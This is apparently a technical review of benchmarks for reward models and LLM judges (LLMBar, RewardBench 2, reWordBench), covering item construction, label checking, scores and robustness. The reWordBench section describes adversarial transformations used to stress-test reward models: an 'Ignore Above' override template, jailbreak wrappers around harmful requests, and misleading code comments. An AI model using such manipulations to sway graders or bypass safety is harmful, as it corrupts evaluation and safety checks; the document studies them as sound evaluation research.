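At least one of the researchers inspected every pair in LLMBar. To check the labels, they also drew 80 pairs at random and gave each to two of the paper's authors who had not helped to curate the set and didn't know the labels. The two chose the same response in 18 of 20 natural pairs and 57 of 60 adversarial pairs, or 94% overall. For comparison, the researchers cite agreement rates of 66% for AlpacaFarm and 63% for MT-Bench.

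The comparison slightly favors LLMBar. Its annotators were experts who knew what the set was for, and they judged only which response follows the prompt better, a narrower question. The researchers had also removed pairs on which people might reasonably disagree. Removing such pairs is right for a test set, though, and the gap of about 30 points is large enough to be meaningful despite these differences.

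The sample has only 60 pairs, so with 57 agreements, the true agreement rate for the adversarial part could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 98%. Two people can also agree on a wrong label, so agreement is only indirect evidence that the labels are right.

More recent work suggests that careless annotation does not fully explain the older figures. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had 20 graduate-level annotators compare responses to 50 questions, with different people seeing the same pair in opposite orders. The two verdicts conflicted in 14.5% of pairs when the responses came from models of clearly different ability, and in 33.2% when one model had written all the responses. These annotators could also call a tie, which leaves more room for disagreement than LLMBar's forced choice. Still, people seem to agree more often when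 the responses clearly differ, as they do in LLMBar because of its altered prompts.

### Scores since 2023

GPT-4 had the best result with the plain prompt, at 73.1%. This is an average that gives the four adversarial subsets equal weight. Weighting every pair equally lowers it to about 71%, because Neighbor is the largest subset and the one on which GPT-4 did worst.

Better prompting raised GPT-4's average accuracy to 82.8%. GPT-4 received a list of rules, wrote up to three questions that a good response should satisfy, and wrote its own answer to the prompt before comparing the two responses. Its accuracy rose from 64.2% to 85.4% on Neighbor but fell from 76.6% to 72.3% on GPTOut.

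Most of the improvement came from the rules, which alone raised the score to 80.8%. One rule is that a response should contain neither more nor less than the prompt asks for. This closely matches the standard used for the labels, so some of the gain probably came from telling GPT-4 what the test counts as better. The plain score is therefore closer to a measure of how a judge chooses by its own preferences, while the improved score is closer to a measure of how well it can choose when it knows the standard.

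By contrast, asking GPT-4 to reason before choosing reduced its score with the rules from 80.8% to 76.6%. Zeng and colleagues found that GPT-4 often favoured the better-looking response even more strongly in its written reasoning.

Newer models did not always do better. *CARMO* (2024), which proposes having judges generate their own criteria, also reports scores for several models without that method. On Neighbor, GPT-4o got 50.7%, Llama 3.1 70B got 47.4% and GPT-4o-mini got 39.6%. GPT-4 got 53.0%, eleven points below the 2023 figure. Differences in the judging prompt or the version of GPT-4 could explain the gap, and either would make it risky to compare scores across papers. All four models were right on at least 88% of the natural pairs, so the difficulty lay in the adversarial ones.

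In 2025, Feng and colleagues ran thirteen judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-Chat, on the adversarial part of LLMBar. They used the results to check another test, which needs no human labels and measures how often a judge contradicts itself when the order of two responses changes. Judges that contradicted themselves more also made more errors on LLMBar, with a rank correlation of 0.80. This supports the idea that LLMBar measures something general about judges, although a correlation is easy to obtain across thirteen models of very different strength.

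The latest scores come from *VERA* (Xu, Razak and colleagues, 2026), which trained small judges based on Qwen3, a family of open models. After ordinary training on examples of judgments, the versions with 8 and 14 billion parameters averaged 56.1% and 55.0% on the adversarial part. The paper's method estimates from a model's internal activity whether a verdict is likely to be right, then uses the estimate to choose which mistakes to emphasise in further training. This raised the averages to 65.0% and 70.2%.

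The larger of these judges comes close to GPT-4's plain result from 2023, but the improvement came with a drop in accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, from 81.1% to 57.3%. Xu and colleagues recovered much of that loss with extra training on safety examples. Their results show that ordinary training on judgments can leave a small judge barely above chance on LLMBar. Both of their models are far weaker than the strongest available in 2026, so the scores leave open whether LLMBar is still difficult for the best judges.

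### LLMBar inside RewardBench

Many reward models have been tested on these pairs through *RewardBench* (Lambert et al., 2024). Its Chat Hard section contains all 419 of them and only 37 other pairs, which come from MT-Bench. LLMBar's adversarial pairs alone make up 70% of the section.

In the Chat section, many of the chosen responses come from a stronger model and the rejected ones from a weaker model. The adversarial part of Chat Hard often reverses this. A reward model that mainly rewards polished text will therefore score higher on Chat and lower on the adversarial part of Chat Hard, while one that penalizes polish will do the opposite. Developers who look only at the overall average could miss both biases, because a gain in one section can cancel a loss in the other.

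## RewardBench 2: real users' prompts altered by a language model

LLMBar's prompts came from public collections that developers also use for training. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues wanted prompts that no model had seen. Four of the test's six parts, which contain 1,313 of its 1,865 prompts, use questions that people typed into a chatbot. The questions come from unreleased conversations in WildChat, a project that collects chats with users' consent.

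Classifiers sorted the prompts by quality and topic, and the researchers narrowed about 3,000 candidates down to the final set. They compared the prompts with twenty common chatbot tests and found no overlap. For the other two parts, they took prompts about refusals from an existing dataset, CoCoNot, and wrote their own questions with several right answers.

Every item has one right response and three wrong ones, except in that last part. Three of the parts use different methods to produce wrong responses.

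### Focus: three answers to other questions

Focus, the largest part with 495 items, uses LLMBar's method. A language model rewrites the user's prompt with slight differences, and answers to the altered prompts become the three rejected responses. In one item, the user asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The chosen response gives the arguments on each side. The rejected responses may be accurate and well written, but they don't answer the question. They discuss the effects on postwar international relations, the long-term environmental damage, and the shift in American public opinion.

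RewardBench 2 lacks two features that made LLMBar's scores hard to interpret. Malik and colleagues didn't select items that a judge got wrong, and they didn't use a stronger model only for the wrong answers. Eight models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, generated the responses. Using many models also limits another bias the researchers found, in which reward models slightly favour text from the model they were built on.

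Focus is still one-sided, since an answer to an altered prompt is always a rejected response. A person wrote the original prompt and a language model wrote the altered ones, so the answers could reflect that difference. For example, the atomic bomb question is in lower case and has no question mark. A language model would probably write a tidier, more specific prompt, which might get a slightly different kind of answer.

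Each item already has an original prompt, three altered prompts and four responses, so scoring all four responses under every prompt would remove this risk. If each response suits only its own prompt, a scorer that ignores the prompt would pick the same response under all four prompts and score exactly 25%. Malik and colleagues score the responses only under the original prompt and don't report testing a scorer that ignores the prompt.

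### Precise Instruction Following: one added sentence

In Precise Instruction Following (160 items), RewardBench 2 adds a constraint to the user's prompt. For example, it adds "Please use an emoji at the end of every sentence." to a user's question about the root meaning of "politics". All four responses answer the longer prompt, but only one follows the constraint throughout. A program can check whether a response follows the constraint, so nobody has to judge which response is better overall.

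A prompt like this contains two tasks that can conflict. If a poor answer had all the emojis and an excellent one missed a few, people could reasonably disagree about which was better. Malik and colleagues therefore took all four responses to a prompt from the same model, which keeps their quality roughly equal. They also read every item to make sure that obeying the constraint hadn't spoiled the answer. They dropped constraints that made no sense for a prompt, such as a rule about variable names in a question that didn't involve code, and some very strict ones, including a rule that each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet.

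Responses from the same model can still differ in style. An emoji after every sentence is conspicuous, for example, and a reward model might raise or lower its score for that response whatever the prompt asks. Still, this is the hardest part of RewardBench 2 for all 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list, with scores from 35.0% to 66.3%.

### Factuality: errors made on request

For Factuality (475 items), the researchers collected two kinds of wrong response. Some came from models that made a mistake while answering the user's question normally, and others came from models instructed to include subtle factual errors.

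Malik and colleagues built versions of the test from natural errors, from requested errors, and from a mixture of the two. Reward models scored lowest on the version with only natural errors, so the requested errors were easier to detect.

One published item suggests a reason. A rejected response to a question about Test and one-day cricket mentions a "bat-smacking bonus" for sixes. No such rule exists, and it reads more like a requested error than an honest mistake. Requested errors may be cruder or more numerous than natural ones, or they may come with a change in tone. The comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations. A change in tone would be the most serious problem for a test, because a reward model could then use it to find the wrong response without knowing anything about cricket.

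Natural errors alone would have produced too few items, so RewardBench 2 combines 213 natural cases with 269 requested ones. These add up to 482, seven more than the published total. It also compares taking all four responses in an item from one model with drawing them at random from several. Neither method was clearly harder, and scores on the two correlated above 0.85. The benchmark uses the random draw to match most of its other parts.

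Altered prompts avoid part of this problem because the model that writes a rejected response for Focus receives an ordinary question and is not told to answer it incorrectly.

### How carefully the labels were checked

The amount of checking varies a good deal between the parts:

| Part | Items | Wrong responses | Check on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Natural and requested errors | Two judge models had to agree; people checked a sample |
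| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | Responses that break the constraint | A program checked the constraint; people read every item |
| Math | 183 | Natural wrong answers | Majority vote among model answers; people checked every item |
| Safety | 450 | Mostly help with requests that call for a refusal | GPT-4o applied written criteria; people checked every item |
| Focus | 495 | Answers to altered prompts | People checked the method, not every item |
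| Ties | 102 | Incorrect answers to questions with several right ones | People checked the items |

In Factuality, GPT-4o first labelled each response as accurate or inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of each item's four responses. The researchers discarded the items on which the two models disagreed, about 30% of the total. Agreement between two models is useful evidence, but this filter can't catch a mistake that both make, and it tends to remove items with errors that are hard for models to detect.

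The verdicts also seem to depend on the instructions given to the judge. Claude had agreed with the label on every item that was kept, yet it scored only 73.3% when Malik and colleagues later evaluated it on the finished part. Much of the gap probably comes from the evaluation's different instructions, which asked either for the best response or for a separate rating of each one. A single agreement between two judges is therefore weaker support for a label than it sounds.

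Malik and colleagues considered filtering unnecessary for Focus because the method itself separates the right response from the wrong ones. LLMBar gives some reason for caution, since GPT-4 sometimes changed a prompt so little that one answer would suit both versions. Focus uses three altered prompts per item, and this error could occur in any of them. If 2% of altered prompts were too close to the original, about 6% of items would have a second good response (1 − 0.98³ ≈ 0.059).

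The best score on Focus, 98.4%, gives a rough upper limit on how many of its 495 items have two equally good responses. A model with that score misses only eight items. It would have to guess on items with two equally good responses and would miss about half of them, so there would be at most about 16, or 3%. This estimate assumes that the model can't recognise the response labelled as right in some other way, but a model trained on data built in the same way might be able to.

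### Training on data built like the test

Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models on two collections of preference pairs. One is Ai2's Tulu collection, with about 270,000 pairs of model responses that GPT-4o compared. The other is a collection of about 80,000 pairs that the company Skywork AI selected from public datasets. These are the Focus scores of the best model for each combination:

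| Starting model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B SFT | 71.3% | 93.7% | 88.9% |
| Tulu 8B DPO | 72.3% | 89.3% | 85.5% |
| Tulu 8B RL | 72.5% | 86.3% | 84.8% |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 76.2% | 92.3% | 90.7% |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 76.0% | 83.4% | 81.4% |

The Skywork data gave better overall results than the Tulu data with every starting model, by 7 to 22 points. With Tulu 8B SFT, however, it gave a lower score on Factuality, 62.9% compared with 74.3%.

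Nor does the gap depend on one lucky choice of training length. With one, two and three passes through the data, the Skywork version of Tulu 8B SFT scored 82.6%, 93.7% and 88.7% on Focus, and the Tulu version scored 59.8%, 71.3% and 69.7%. (The column names in the paper's table of these results are out of order, but rows that also appear in the main results show which column is Focus.)

One possible explanation is that some of the Skywork data came from the same kind of procedure as Focus. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists 8,504 pairs from a dataset called OffsetBias among its 81,973. Overlap between the prompts themselves is a separate explanation, and an unlikely one because the Focus prompts were unreleased.

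### How OffsetBias alters instructions

Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, wanted to train judges to resist attractive but wrong responses. For 3,062 of their pairs, they adapted the method behind LLMBar's GPTInst subset:

1. GPT-4 receives an instruction and writes a similar but different one, under the same three conditions as in LLMBar.
2. GPT-4 checks whether the two instructions ask for the same thing.
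3. A weaker model answers the original instruction, or the researchers use the answer already in the dataset. This becomes the chosen response.
4. GPT-4 answers the altered instruction, and this becomes the rejected response.

The other 5,442 pairs have rejected responses with deliberate faults, such as a wrong fact or a missing part. Park and colleagues then dropped pairs that two weaker judges both got right. This filter and the quality checks together removed about 60% of what they had generated.

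Park and colleagues tested the data on a judge based on Llama 3 8B. With all of OffsetBias in its training data, the judge scored 81.4% on LLMBar. Without the altered-instruction pairs, which made up only about 1% of the training data, it scored 67.2%. On two other tests, removing them lowered the score by less than half a point. They attribute the drop on LLMBar to the similarity between their method and GPTInst.

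That result makes the explanation for Focus plausible. The altered-instruction pairs make up less than 4% of the Skywork data, but an even smaller share had a large effect on LLMBar.

It is less clear what the judge learned from them. In OffsetBias, as in much of LLMBar, the stronger writer usually produced the rejected response, so a judge could improve by learning to distrust polished text. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their data introduces a bias in the opposite direction. When they added it to an existing reward model, accuracy on RewardBench's Chat Hard section rose from 65.1% to 80.7%, while accuracy on the easier Chat section fell from 99.4% to 97.2%. This pattern is consistent with the model having learned to distrust polished text.

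But the results on LLMBar's subsets suggest that the judge learned more than to distrust GPT-4's style. Adding OffsetBias raised its accuracy from 73.4% to 91.8% on GPTInst and from 64.2% to 81.0% on Neighbor, where the altered prompts came from a search instead of GPT-4. On GPTOut, it rose only from 59.6% to 60.6%. GPT-4 wrote the rejected responses there too, but they answer the original prompt badly instead of answering another one. If distrust of GPT-4's style were the main effect, GPTOut should have improved more. This evidence is modest, though, because GPTOut has only 47 pairs.

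### Self-Taught Evaluators

In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) used altered instructions to train a judge without human preference labels. They chose 20,582 WildChat prompts that called for reasoning. The language model Mixtral answered each prompt, wrote a new instruction that was "highly relevant but not semantically identical", and answered that too. The second answer became the rejected response to the original prompt. Mixtral wrote both answers, so these pairs don't have the difference between a weak and a strong writer that OffsetBias's pairs have.

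The judge, which started as Llama 3 70B Instruct, then compared the two responses up to 15 times, writing out its reasoning. The researchers kept one comparison that reached the intended verdict and dropped the pair if none did. They trained the judge on these comparisons and repeated the process with the improved judge.

After five rounds, accuracy on Chat Hard rose from 58.9% to 84.2%. In a separate comparison using ordinary training, a judge trained with altered instructions scored 83.8% on RewardBench as a whole, while one trained with bad answers requested directly from a model scored 80.7%. This fits the Factuality result, where requested errors were easier to spot and so would probably teach a judge less.

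Two other results from the same paper suggest that a high score doesn't depend only on building training data the way the test was built. After four rounds, training on HelpSteer2, a collection of ordinary pairs with human ratings, raised Chat Hard accuracy to 77.2%, not far below the 80.3% from altered instructions at the same stage. When Wang and colleagues used coding prompts from WildChat, apparently altered by the same method, Chat Hard accuracy fell to 55.9%, so the kind of prompt evidently matters as well as the method.

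So the link between OffsetBias and the high Focus scores is still a conjecture. The Skywork collection also differs from Tulu's in its prompts, its writers and the models that labelled it, and any of these could contribute to the scores. None of these papers reports the direct test, which would be to remove the 3,062 altered-instruction pairs, train again and measure Focus.

I think the conjecture is probably partly right, but that wouldn't make the high scores worthless. If a reward model has learned from such pairs to check whether a response answers the question, it has the skill Focus is meant to measure. It is unclear how much of the score comes from that skill and how much from cues that work only on pairs built this way.

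### Recovering the question from the answer

A method called FLIP gives some idea of how far the match between question and answer can go by itself. Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, show a language model only the response and have it guess the instruction. The score is the word overlap between the guess and the real prompt, measured by F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{words in common}}{\text{words in the prompt} + \text{words in the guess}}$$

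A shortened version of the atomic bomb prompt might read "What were the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb?" A model given the right response might guess "What were the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb?" The prompt and the guess each have 11 words and share 10, so the score is 20/22, or 0.91. A model given the response about the environment might guess "What were the environmental effects of the atomic bombings?" That guess has nine words, five of which match the prompt, so the score is 10/20, or 0.50.

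FLIP averaged 59.6% on Focus across 13 models with at most 8 billion parameters. The best of three ordinary ways of using the same models as judges averaged 27.3%, barely above chance. Qwen3 8B had the highest FLIP score, 72.2%.

FLIP did far worse on the other three parts in the comparison, scoring 27.9% on Factuality, 27.2% on Math and 23.3% on Precise Instruction Following. We would expect this because FLIP works by guessing the question from the answer. A wrong answer about cricket still shows that the question was about cricket, but an answer to a different question leads to a different guess.

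The Focus result is partly reassuring, because FLIP uses the prompt and can't succeed just by preferring a certain style. But the result also shows that a fairly crude comparison is enough to get more than half of the items right. Many responses restate their question in the opening sentence, as the ones about the atomic bomb do, and a reward model could learn to compare that sentence with the prompt and give little weight to the rest.

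### The best scores, and what they predict

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, scored the 98.4% on Focus and also had the best overall average in Malik and colleagues' results, at 84.1%. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that it was still first on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard in March 2026. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (*Skywork-Reward-V2*, 2025) built its training data by expanding a later version of the 80,000-pair Skywork collection to 26 million pairs.

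General chatbots acting as judges scored lower on Focus, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 80.5% and Claude Opus 4 at 86.2%. Yet Gemini beat the Skywork model on Math by 89.8% to 77.6%, so it is hardly weaker in general. Specialised training data is a natural explanation for the Skywork model's lead on Focus. The same data may also have influenced many other reward models. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 on the original RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data.

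A newer judge has a higher average, though on a slightly different test. Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rubrics*, used 100 items from each part, with their correct answers, to develop written instructions for judges, and tested the judges on the remaining items. They left out Ties. These are the results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, next to the Skywork model's scores on all items:

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | With instructions | Skywork-Reward-V2 |
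|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 69.1% | 84.4% | 84.6% |
| Precise Instruction Following | 45.0% | 76.1% | 66.3% |
| Math | 70.7% | 84.7% | 77.6% |
| Safety | 68.0% | 96.4% | 96.7% |
| Focus | 88.6% | 92.3% | 98.4% |
| Average of these five | 68.3% | 86.8% | 84.7% |

Focus improved the least, probably because it had the least room to improve. The instructions seem to teach a judge which responses a particular part of the benchmark counts as better. When Yue and colleagues gave Qwen3 8B the instructions developed on Focus, its accuracy on Factuality fell from 52% to 41%, perhaps because a judge that concentrates on whether a response is on topic can overlook whether it is true.

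To test whether a high score leads to a better chatbot, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses to prompts from seven chatbot tests. The average score on RewardBench 2 predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.87. Scores on the Focus part predicted them less well than scores on most other parts, which the researchers attribute to a lack of chatbot tests that measure what Focus measures.

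Malik and colleagues report results for two reward models built on Tulu 8B SFT. The first, trained on Skywork data, scored 93.7% on Focus, and the second, trained on Tulu data, scored 59.8%. When the reward models chose among responses, the first led to an average of 50.0 on the chatbot tests and the second to 53.6. In reinforcement learning, which was measured on a different group of tests, the chatbots reached 57.0 with the first and 59.5 with the second. Malik and colleagues attribute weak reinforcement learning results like the first model's to a mismatch between the prompts used to train the reward model and those used to train the chatbot. That mismatch can matter more than the benchmark score. Another reward model, built on Llama 8B Instruct, scored 72.9% on RewardBench 2 but raised the chatbot's average only from 54.1 to 54.5.

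## reWordBench: paraphrasing an existing test set

Wu and colleagues built reWordBench to test whether a reward model's ranking stays the same after changes that shouldn't matter, whereas RewardBench 2's altered prompts test whether the model detects a change in the request. They applied 28 transformations to RewardBench's prompts and responses and kept the original preference labels.

### The order has to survive

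A transformation turns a prompt *x* and a response *y* into new versions, *x̃* and *ỹ*. With *y*ʷ as the chosen response and *y*ˡ as the rejected one, the criterion is

$$\mathbb{1}[r(x,y^w) > r(x,y^l)] = \mathbb{1}[r(\tilde{x},\tilde{y}^w) > r(\tilde{x},\tilde{y}^l)]$$

𝟙 is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose a model gives the two ocean responses scores of 2.0 and 0.5. If the scores for the paraphrased versions are 1.1 and 0.9, the model passes, although both scores have changed. If they are 0.9 and 1.1, it fails.

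Most rewrites change the quality of a text at least slightly. Testing the order of the two responses avoids having to decide how much a small flaw, such as added quotation marks, should change a score, as long as the flaw affects both responses equally.

This criterion suits best-of-N sampling, which uses only the order of the scores, but it can miss a problem in reinforcement learning, which uses the scores themselves. Wu and colleagues found that some transformations barely affected accuracy but changed the scores drastically, which they think could make reinforcement learning unstable.

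The published results also measure the criterion only indirectly. They give the drop in pair accuracy after each transformation, which is a net figure. If a model ranks 90 of 100 pairs correctly, and rewriting reverses 15 of those but corrects 5 of the 10 errors, accuracy falls by 10 points although the order changed in 20 pairs. QRM-Llama3.1-8B's accuracy even rose, from 70.6% to 83.5%, when a template added meaningless phrases such as "and true is true" to every text. This still fails the formal criterion, because the order changed in at least 12.9% of the pairs.

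### The 28 transformations

| Group | Number | What the transformations do |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 9 | Add fixed or random text, change the spacing, or encode the prompt in a simple cipher |
| Natural changes | 10 | Paraphrase the text or imitate typing, speech-recognition and scanning errors |
| Domain-specific changes | 9 | Target Python code (4), mathematics (1) and safety (4) |

One template, Ignore Above, puts the chosen response before the prompt. The ocean prompt then begins with "Dolphin and shark." in quotation marks, then an instruction to ignore that text, and then the original request. The two responses stay the same.

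One of the natural changes replaces a letter in 30% of the words with a neighbouring letter on the keyboard, so that "ocean" becomes "pcean". Another swaps letters for characters that look the same but have different character codes, such as the Cyrillic "е" for the Latin "e", so the model receives different input.

In one domain-specific example, the prompt asks for a Python function that picks the integers out of a list. The chosen code does this, while the rejected code builds the right list but then returns the original one. The transformation adds the comment "# bad" to every line of the chosen code and "# good" to every line of the rejected code. Python ignores comments, so the chosen code still works and the rejected code still doesn't. The safety transformations wrap a harmful request in text that people have used to get chatbots to break their safety rules, but a refusal is still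 the better response.

The comments and Ignore Above depend on the preference label, so they don't treat the two responses equally. This hardly matters for the code, because only one of the programs works. Ignore Above is more doubtful, because a user who says to ignore "Dolphin and shark" might not want exactly that text back. It isn't wholly unreasonable for a reward model to score that response lower.

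Templates can also contain mistakes. One of the ciphers moves each letter two places forward in the alphabet, but the instructions in the published example give the shift as 13. The sample text that follows uses the correct shift, so the prompt is inconsistent. The error may appear only in the paper.

### How Llama paraphrased the test

Wu and colleagues paraphrased the texts with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta. They told it to keep the style, leave the meaning completely unchanged and reply with only the paraphrase. The instruction has a slot for only one text, so the model apparently rewrote the prompt and each response separately, without the others as context.

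This can change how the two responses compare. In the ocean example, "Dolphin and shark" became "Shark and dolphin" and stayed at three words. The rejected response grew from eight words to fourteen: "The ocean is home to a variety of creatures, including sharks, whales, and dolphins." The label is still right, but a reward model that favours longer responses is now more likely to get the pair wrong.

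Two other transformations produce looser paraphrases. Back-translation translates a text into Spanish and back into English five times. Back-transcription converts the text to speech with one program and transcribes the speech with another. For these two, and for a transformation that deletes a random word, the new text had to have an embedding similarity of at least 0.7 to the original. If it fell short, the researchers reran the transformation up to ten times, and they left out any item that never passed. Llama's paraphrases didn't have to meet a threshold.

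A similarity of 0.7 is a weak requirement. In the published examples, back-transcription turns "Dolphin and shark" into "Dolphin in Shark", which no longer clearly names two animals. Back-translation turns the request into a statement, "It names two animal species that live in the ocean." Contrast Instructions pairs prompts that have similarities of 0.75 to 0.9 but different right answers. Those scores come from a different encoder, so they aren't directly comparable, but two texts can evidently score well above 0.7 and still ask for different things.

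Wu and colleagues also checked transformed texts by hand and found them reasonable. They call these checks small-scale and give neither a sample size nor an error rate, so we don't know how often Llama kept the meaning. A paraphrase that made the original label wrong would look like a failure of the reward model.

### Results for the leading models

Wu and colleagues took their models from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024. They tested seven reward models and three judge models, and added GPT-4o as a general-purpose judge. These are selected results for GPT-4o and for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, an older relative of the model that later led RewardBench 2:

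| Transformation | Skywork, before | Skywork, after | GPT-4o, before | GPT-4o, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks | 91.2% | 91.7% | 88% | 87% |
| Ignore Above | 91.2% | 82.2% | 88% | 85% |
| Paraphrase | 90.5% | 75.0% | 85% | 79% |
| Back-translation | 90.5% | 75.3% | 85% | 70% |
| Look-alike characters | 90.5% | 58.8% | 85% | 76% |
| Deleted characters | 90.5% | 88.0% | 85% | 82% |
| "Bad" and "good" comments | 92.7% | 22.0% | 99% | 69% |
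| Other response's code added | 92.7% | 14.6% | 99% | 45% |

The starting figures differ because each transformation applies only to some of the items.

All eleven models lost between 7 and 16 points when the test set was paraphrased. Each lost less when a character was deleted from 30% of the words, which lowered ten of the eleven by 6 points or less. A paraphrase reads better than a text full of typos, but it replaces the wording of both responses and can change how much detail they contain or how they differ in tone. Typos leave the content and style of both responses almost unchanged.

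The last row of the table has the most extreme result. This transformation adds the rejected code to the end of the chosen code, and the chosen code to the end of the rejected code. The added lines come after the function has returned, so they never run. Both responses now contain the same two pieces of code in opposite orders, and the correct response is the one with the working code first. The Skywork model scored that response higher only 14.6% of the time, so it usually gave the higher score to the response with the working code last.

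The safety templates affected some models far more than others. One template barely changed the Skywork model's accuracy (90.8% to 90.0%) but lowered the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Self-Taught Evaluators judge from 90.6% to 8.2%. Another template raised the Skywork model's accuracy to 95.3%, perhaps because the added text made the harmful request easier to recognise.

Of the seven scoring models, the one that did best on the original items lost its lead after 18 of the 28 transformations. Wu and colleagues conclude that RewardBench may not rank reward models reliably. This evidence is weakened by how small the lead was, since four of the seven models scored between 91.2% and 92.2% on the full set. If first place had been chosen at random from those four after each transformation, the original leader would have lost it about 21 times out of 28.

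Some models fell much further than others. When the researchers encoded the prompts in a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, one 8-billion-parameter model dropped from 91.9% to 27.6%. A 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, with almost the same score on RewardBench, dropped only to 65.7%.

Wu and colleagues designed all the transformations without looking at any particular model's weaknesses, and they expected a targeted search to hurt performance more. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) later searched automatically for paraphrases that reverse newer models' rankings.

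reWordBench leaves one question open that matters for rephrased prompts in particular. Because it paraphrases the prompt and the responses together, its results don't show which of these rewrites upset the ranking.

### The answer-format flaw

The mathematics transformation came from a flaw in RewardBench. The benchmark's mathematics section pairs reference solutions (chosen) with wrong solutions from a version of GPT-4 (rejected). Every chosen solution puts its final answer in a box, made with a standard typesetting command, while every rejected solution gives it under the header "# Answer". A program could therefore score 100% on this section by looking only for the box.

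One problem asks for angle *B* of a triangle inscribed in a circle, where side *AB* is a diameter and angle *A* is 14°. The angle opposite a diameter is a right angle, so *C* is 90° and *B* is 180 − 90 − 14 = 76°. The chosen solution works this out and puts 76° in a box. The rejected solution mistakes *B* for the right angle and gives 90 under a header. Wu and colleagues swapped the two answer formats, putting 76° under a header and 90 in a box, and left the reasoning unchanged.

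This change reduced the Skywork model's accuracy from 95.3% to 72.7%, so the format determined the order in at least 22.6% of the pairs. A model that relied only on the format would have scored zero, so this one also used other information. The effect varied a good deal between models, and the accuracy of InternLM2-20B, another of the seven, rose from 94.0% to 94.9%.

Wu and colleagues see the drops as a sign that reward models have overfitted to these formats. Swapping the formats lowered the scores of right solutions and raised those of wrong ones, which supports this interpretation. But GPT-4o, a general chatbot that nobody trained to do well on RewardBench's format, also fell from 79% to 59%. Boxed answers are common in worked solutions, so a box may make a solution look more competent. In that case, models could prefer boxed answers without having overfitted to the benchmark, and the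 flaw in the test would still raise their results.

Swapping the formats doesn't remove the other differences between the two sources. People wrote the reference solutions, and *AceMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical language models, reports that such solutions tend to be shorter and less detailed than machine-written ones. *AceMath* suggests that this difference may partly explain scores above 95%. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also mentions that the correct solutions consistently have fewer steps. InternLM2's steady score therefore doesn't prove that the model checks the mathematics.

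A later test, RewardMATH, used rewriting to fix the problem. For each question, it compares a correct solution rewritten by GPT-4 with nine wrong ones written by models. According to *AceMath*, most reward models picked the right solution about 30% of the time or less, where guessing gives 10%. The larger number of wrong answers can't fully explain these low scores. A model that beats any single wrong answer 95% of the time would still get at least 55% of the problems right, because it would fail on at most 9 × 5% = 45%. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues avoided the mismatch by taking right and wrong solutions from the same pool of models.

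### Training with a paraphrase penalty

Wu and colleagues also tried to make a reward model more stable. They started from the human ratings in HelpSteer2 and had Llama paraphrase every response. The model learned to predict the rating *s* while keeping its scores for a response and its paraphrase close together. Training minimised the average of

$$(r(x,y) - s)^2 + \alpha\,(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y}))^2$$

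The first part is the error in predicting the rating. The second is the penalty, weighted by α = 10. Suppose people rated a response 3.0, and the model scores it 3.2 and its paraphrase 2.7. The error contributes 0.2² = 0.04 and the penalty 10 × 0.5² = 2.5, so training mostly reduces the gap between the two scores.

A model could make the penalty zero by giving every response the same score, and only the first part prevents this. Some loss of accuracy is therefore expected as α grows. With Ignore Above, raising α from 0 to 20 increased accuracy on the transformed items from 28.2% to 72.0%, while accuracy on the originals fell from 85.5% to 80.2%.

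The next table compares a standard model with one trained with the penalty at α = 10. The last two columns give the average drop in points:

| Section | Model | Original items | Transformed items | Drop, paraphrase | Drop, other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Standard | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 | 15.9 |
| | With penalty | 90.5% | 82.6% | 1.4 | 8.3 |
| Chat Hard | Standard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 | 17.1 |
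| | With penalty | 66.4% | 57.7% | 6.4 | 8.9 |
| Safety | Standard | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 | 9.1 |
| | With penalty | 78.9% | 73.1% | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | Standard | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 | 21.9 |
| | With penalty | 84.9% | 69.1% | 5.5 | 16.6 |

(The paraphrase figures for Reasoning are puzzling, because the paper says elsewhere that it didn't paraphrase mathematics or code, and the section contains nothing else.)

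The penalty lowered accuracy on the original items by 1.7 to 5.7 points. Accuracy on the transformed items rose by 3 to 4 points in three of the sections but fell by about 2 points in Safety. Wu and colleagues attribute this drop to the lack of safety examples in HelpSteer2.

They emphasise that the penalty roughly halved the total drop on Chat Hard, from 16.6 to 8.7 points. But slightly more than half of that improvement comes from the lower starting score, as does all of the improvement in Safety. Accuracy on transformed items is a better measure, and it shows real but modest gains.

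Subtracting the paraphrase drop from the original accuracy gives each model's approximate accuracy on paraphrased items. On Chat, this is 88.6% for the standard model and 89.1% for the one with the penalty. On Chat Hard, it is 64.0% and 60.0%, so training on paraphrases made the model less accurate on them there. Most of the penalty's benefit came from transformations that were not in the training data, such as typos and templates, which Wu and colleagues regard as remarkable. This suggests that the penalty makes a model less sensitive to surface details in general, including some that separate the close pairs in Chat Hard.

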